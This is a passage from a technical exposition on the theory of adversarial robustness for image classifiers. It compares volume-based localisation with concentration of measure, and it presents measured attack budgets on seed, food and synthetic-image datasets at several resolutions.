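Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in real images. They used the food photographs described earlier and two other datasets, VegSeed and ResynthDB. VegSeed has 300 photographs of each of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the classifier must identify which of ten image generators made each one. They shrank the same images to several sizes, so the content stayed fixed while the dimension changed.

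For each class they calculated the principal directions of the images and drew the smallest box along those directions that contains every image. If the box has volume Vol, their measure is

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}}{n}.$$

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then exp(−λ). The table gives the average over classes and the value for a single box around all classes.

| Dataset | Classes, 32 × 32 | Classes, 96 × 96 | All images, 32 × 32 | All images, 96 × 96 |
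|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box falls from 0.45 to 0.05 as image size increases. A class inside a box of volume exp(−λn) must have a maximum density of at least exp(λn), so the bounded-density theorem gives a guarantee only for perturbations with a mean squared change per pixel value of at least about λ/π. For VegSeed this is 0.25 at the smallest size, equivalent to moving every pixel by half of its range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that typical attacks need only between a ten-thousandth and a millionth, so the theorem guarantees nothing about attacks of that size.

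The exact values of λ are not very reliable. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 pixel values, but 300 photographs vary in at most 299 directions, and a box around them has zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each VegSeed photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class. In almost every direction, the width of the box reflects these operations rather than differences between seeds.

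Even 30,000 independent images would be too few, and the copies are far from independent. When the number of images is close to the number of dimensions, the sample looks much thinner in its narrowest directions than the distribution it came from. For Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between the smallest and the largest size, which is a noticeable part of the increases of 1.42 to 2.11 in the table.

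They also fitted each box to the same images they counted as inside it. Even if the directions are exactly right, a new image has about a 2 in 30,000 chance of falling outside the box in any one direction. With 27,648 directions, it would fall outside in about two of them on average, so the box may miss most of the class.

None of this makes the bounded-density theorem useful here, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that the data's true volume must be very small. But the last two columns show that most of the shrinkage is common to all classes. At 96 × 96, the sides of a class's box are typically 55% as long as those of the whole dataset's box for VegSeed, and 79% for ResynthDB. The classes lie in much the same thin region, and the boxes don't show whether the classes are separated within it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check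 strong localisation for real images.

### Attacks on larger images

If localisation made robustness easier to achieve in practice, larger images should be safer from attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 networks for each dataset and image size, combining each of four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning the input. The next table shows how much attacks had to change the images to fool the most robust of the 16 networks on 90% of those it had classified correctly. The change is given as a mean squared difference, in millionths.

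| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

From the smallest to the largest image size, the necessary change fell by a factor of 15 for the seeds, 6 for the food and 23 for the synthetic images. But the Euclidean distance rose, as it had for the food photographs, from 2.9 to 4.6 for the most robust VegSeed networks. As vectors, images at 400 × 400 are 6.25 times as long as at 64 × 64, so the tolerated change still shrank relative to the image.

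Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label also became easier. On the food photographs, they needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at the smallest image size and 2.6 times at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed vanishes as the dimension grows, but their theorem assumes bounded densities, so, like the original theorem, it is vacuous for these images.

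They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the trend. The averaging argument for enlarged digits gives a partial answer. One can average each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 VegSeed image and pass the result to the best network for 64 × 64. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this combination should withstand a change of about 667 millionths, nine times as much as the best network trained at 256 × 256. (The figure is approximate because the small images were made by interpolation, not block averaging.) Its accuracy would be that of the small network, which is usually lower. Part of the fall in robustness may therefore come from using fine detail to gain accuracy, and a classifier for larger images can avoid that part by ignoring the detail.

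Concentration can't explain the trend either. Averaging k × k blocks is a Lipschitz map with constant 1/k, so by the lemma on Lipschitz maps

$$\alpha_{\text{small}}(b) \leq \alpha_{\text{large}}(kb).$$

At the same mean squared change, the large images are therefore at most as concentrated as the small ones.

### Small volume and concentration

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that localisation violates the assumptions behind the concentration-based theorems. That is correct for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, but Mahloujifar and colleagues assume only that the data distribution is concentrated, with no condition on volume. The surface of a sphere has zero volume in the space around it, and the uniform distribution on it is a standard example of strong concentration. Two small spheres far apart also have zero volume, but together they aren't concentrated at any budget below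 the gap between them. Small volume therefore doesn't determine whether a dataset is concentrated.

Enlarged digit images are an example with real data. Repeating each pixel of a 28 × 28 image in a 2 × 2 block gives a 56 × 56 image. The enlarged images have zero volume in the cube of all 56 × 56 images, but they are an exact copy of the originals with all Euclidean distances doubled, so they are as concentrated as before relative to their size.

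A bounded density does imply concentration. If the density is at most U, any set with half of the probability has a volume of at least 1/(2U). With α for the uniform cube, the lemma for small sets then gives

$$\alpha_{\text{data}}(b_0 + b) \leq U\,\alpha(b) \quad\text{whenever } \alpha(b_0) < \frac{1}{2U}.$$

When U is exponentially large, this particular proof of concentration fails, but the data could still be concentrated for another reason.

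The volume a Gaussian occupies is proportional to the product of its standard deviations in all directions, so many narrow directions can make it tiny. Its concentration, and therefore the budget of 4.65√λ_max calculated earlier, depends only on the widest direction. For example, if we take 3,072 independent coordinates of equal variance and shrink half of them a thousandfold, the volume falls by a factor of 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ and the budget stays the same.

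Pal and colleagues distinguish their property, which compares the data with the uniform distribution, from concentration of measure, which concerns how sets expand under the data's own distribution. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, likewise measures vulnerable inputs by their probability on the surface that carries the data, not by volume in the surrounding space.

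To learn whether robust classifiers exist for photographs, we would have to measure the separation between classes at the perturbation size of interest, after setting aside a small share of ambiguous images. The distance between the closest images from different classes in a sample is only an upper limit on the gap, because unseen images could be closer. To learn how perturbations affect classifiers that still make mistakes, we would have to measure how quickly sets of a given probability expand within each class.

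The direct estimates in the previous section measure this expansion, but mostly for whole datasets and only for small images. The inequality for averaged blocks makes the restriction to small images less serious. If a set of small images expands slowly, the set of all large images that shrink to them expands no faster at the same mean squared change. An estimate at 32 × 32 therefore also limits the risk that concentration can force on larger versions of the same photographs, provided the small images are block averages of the large ones.
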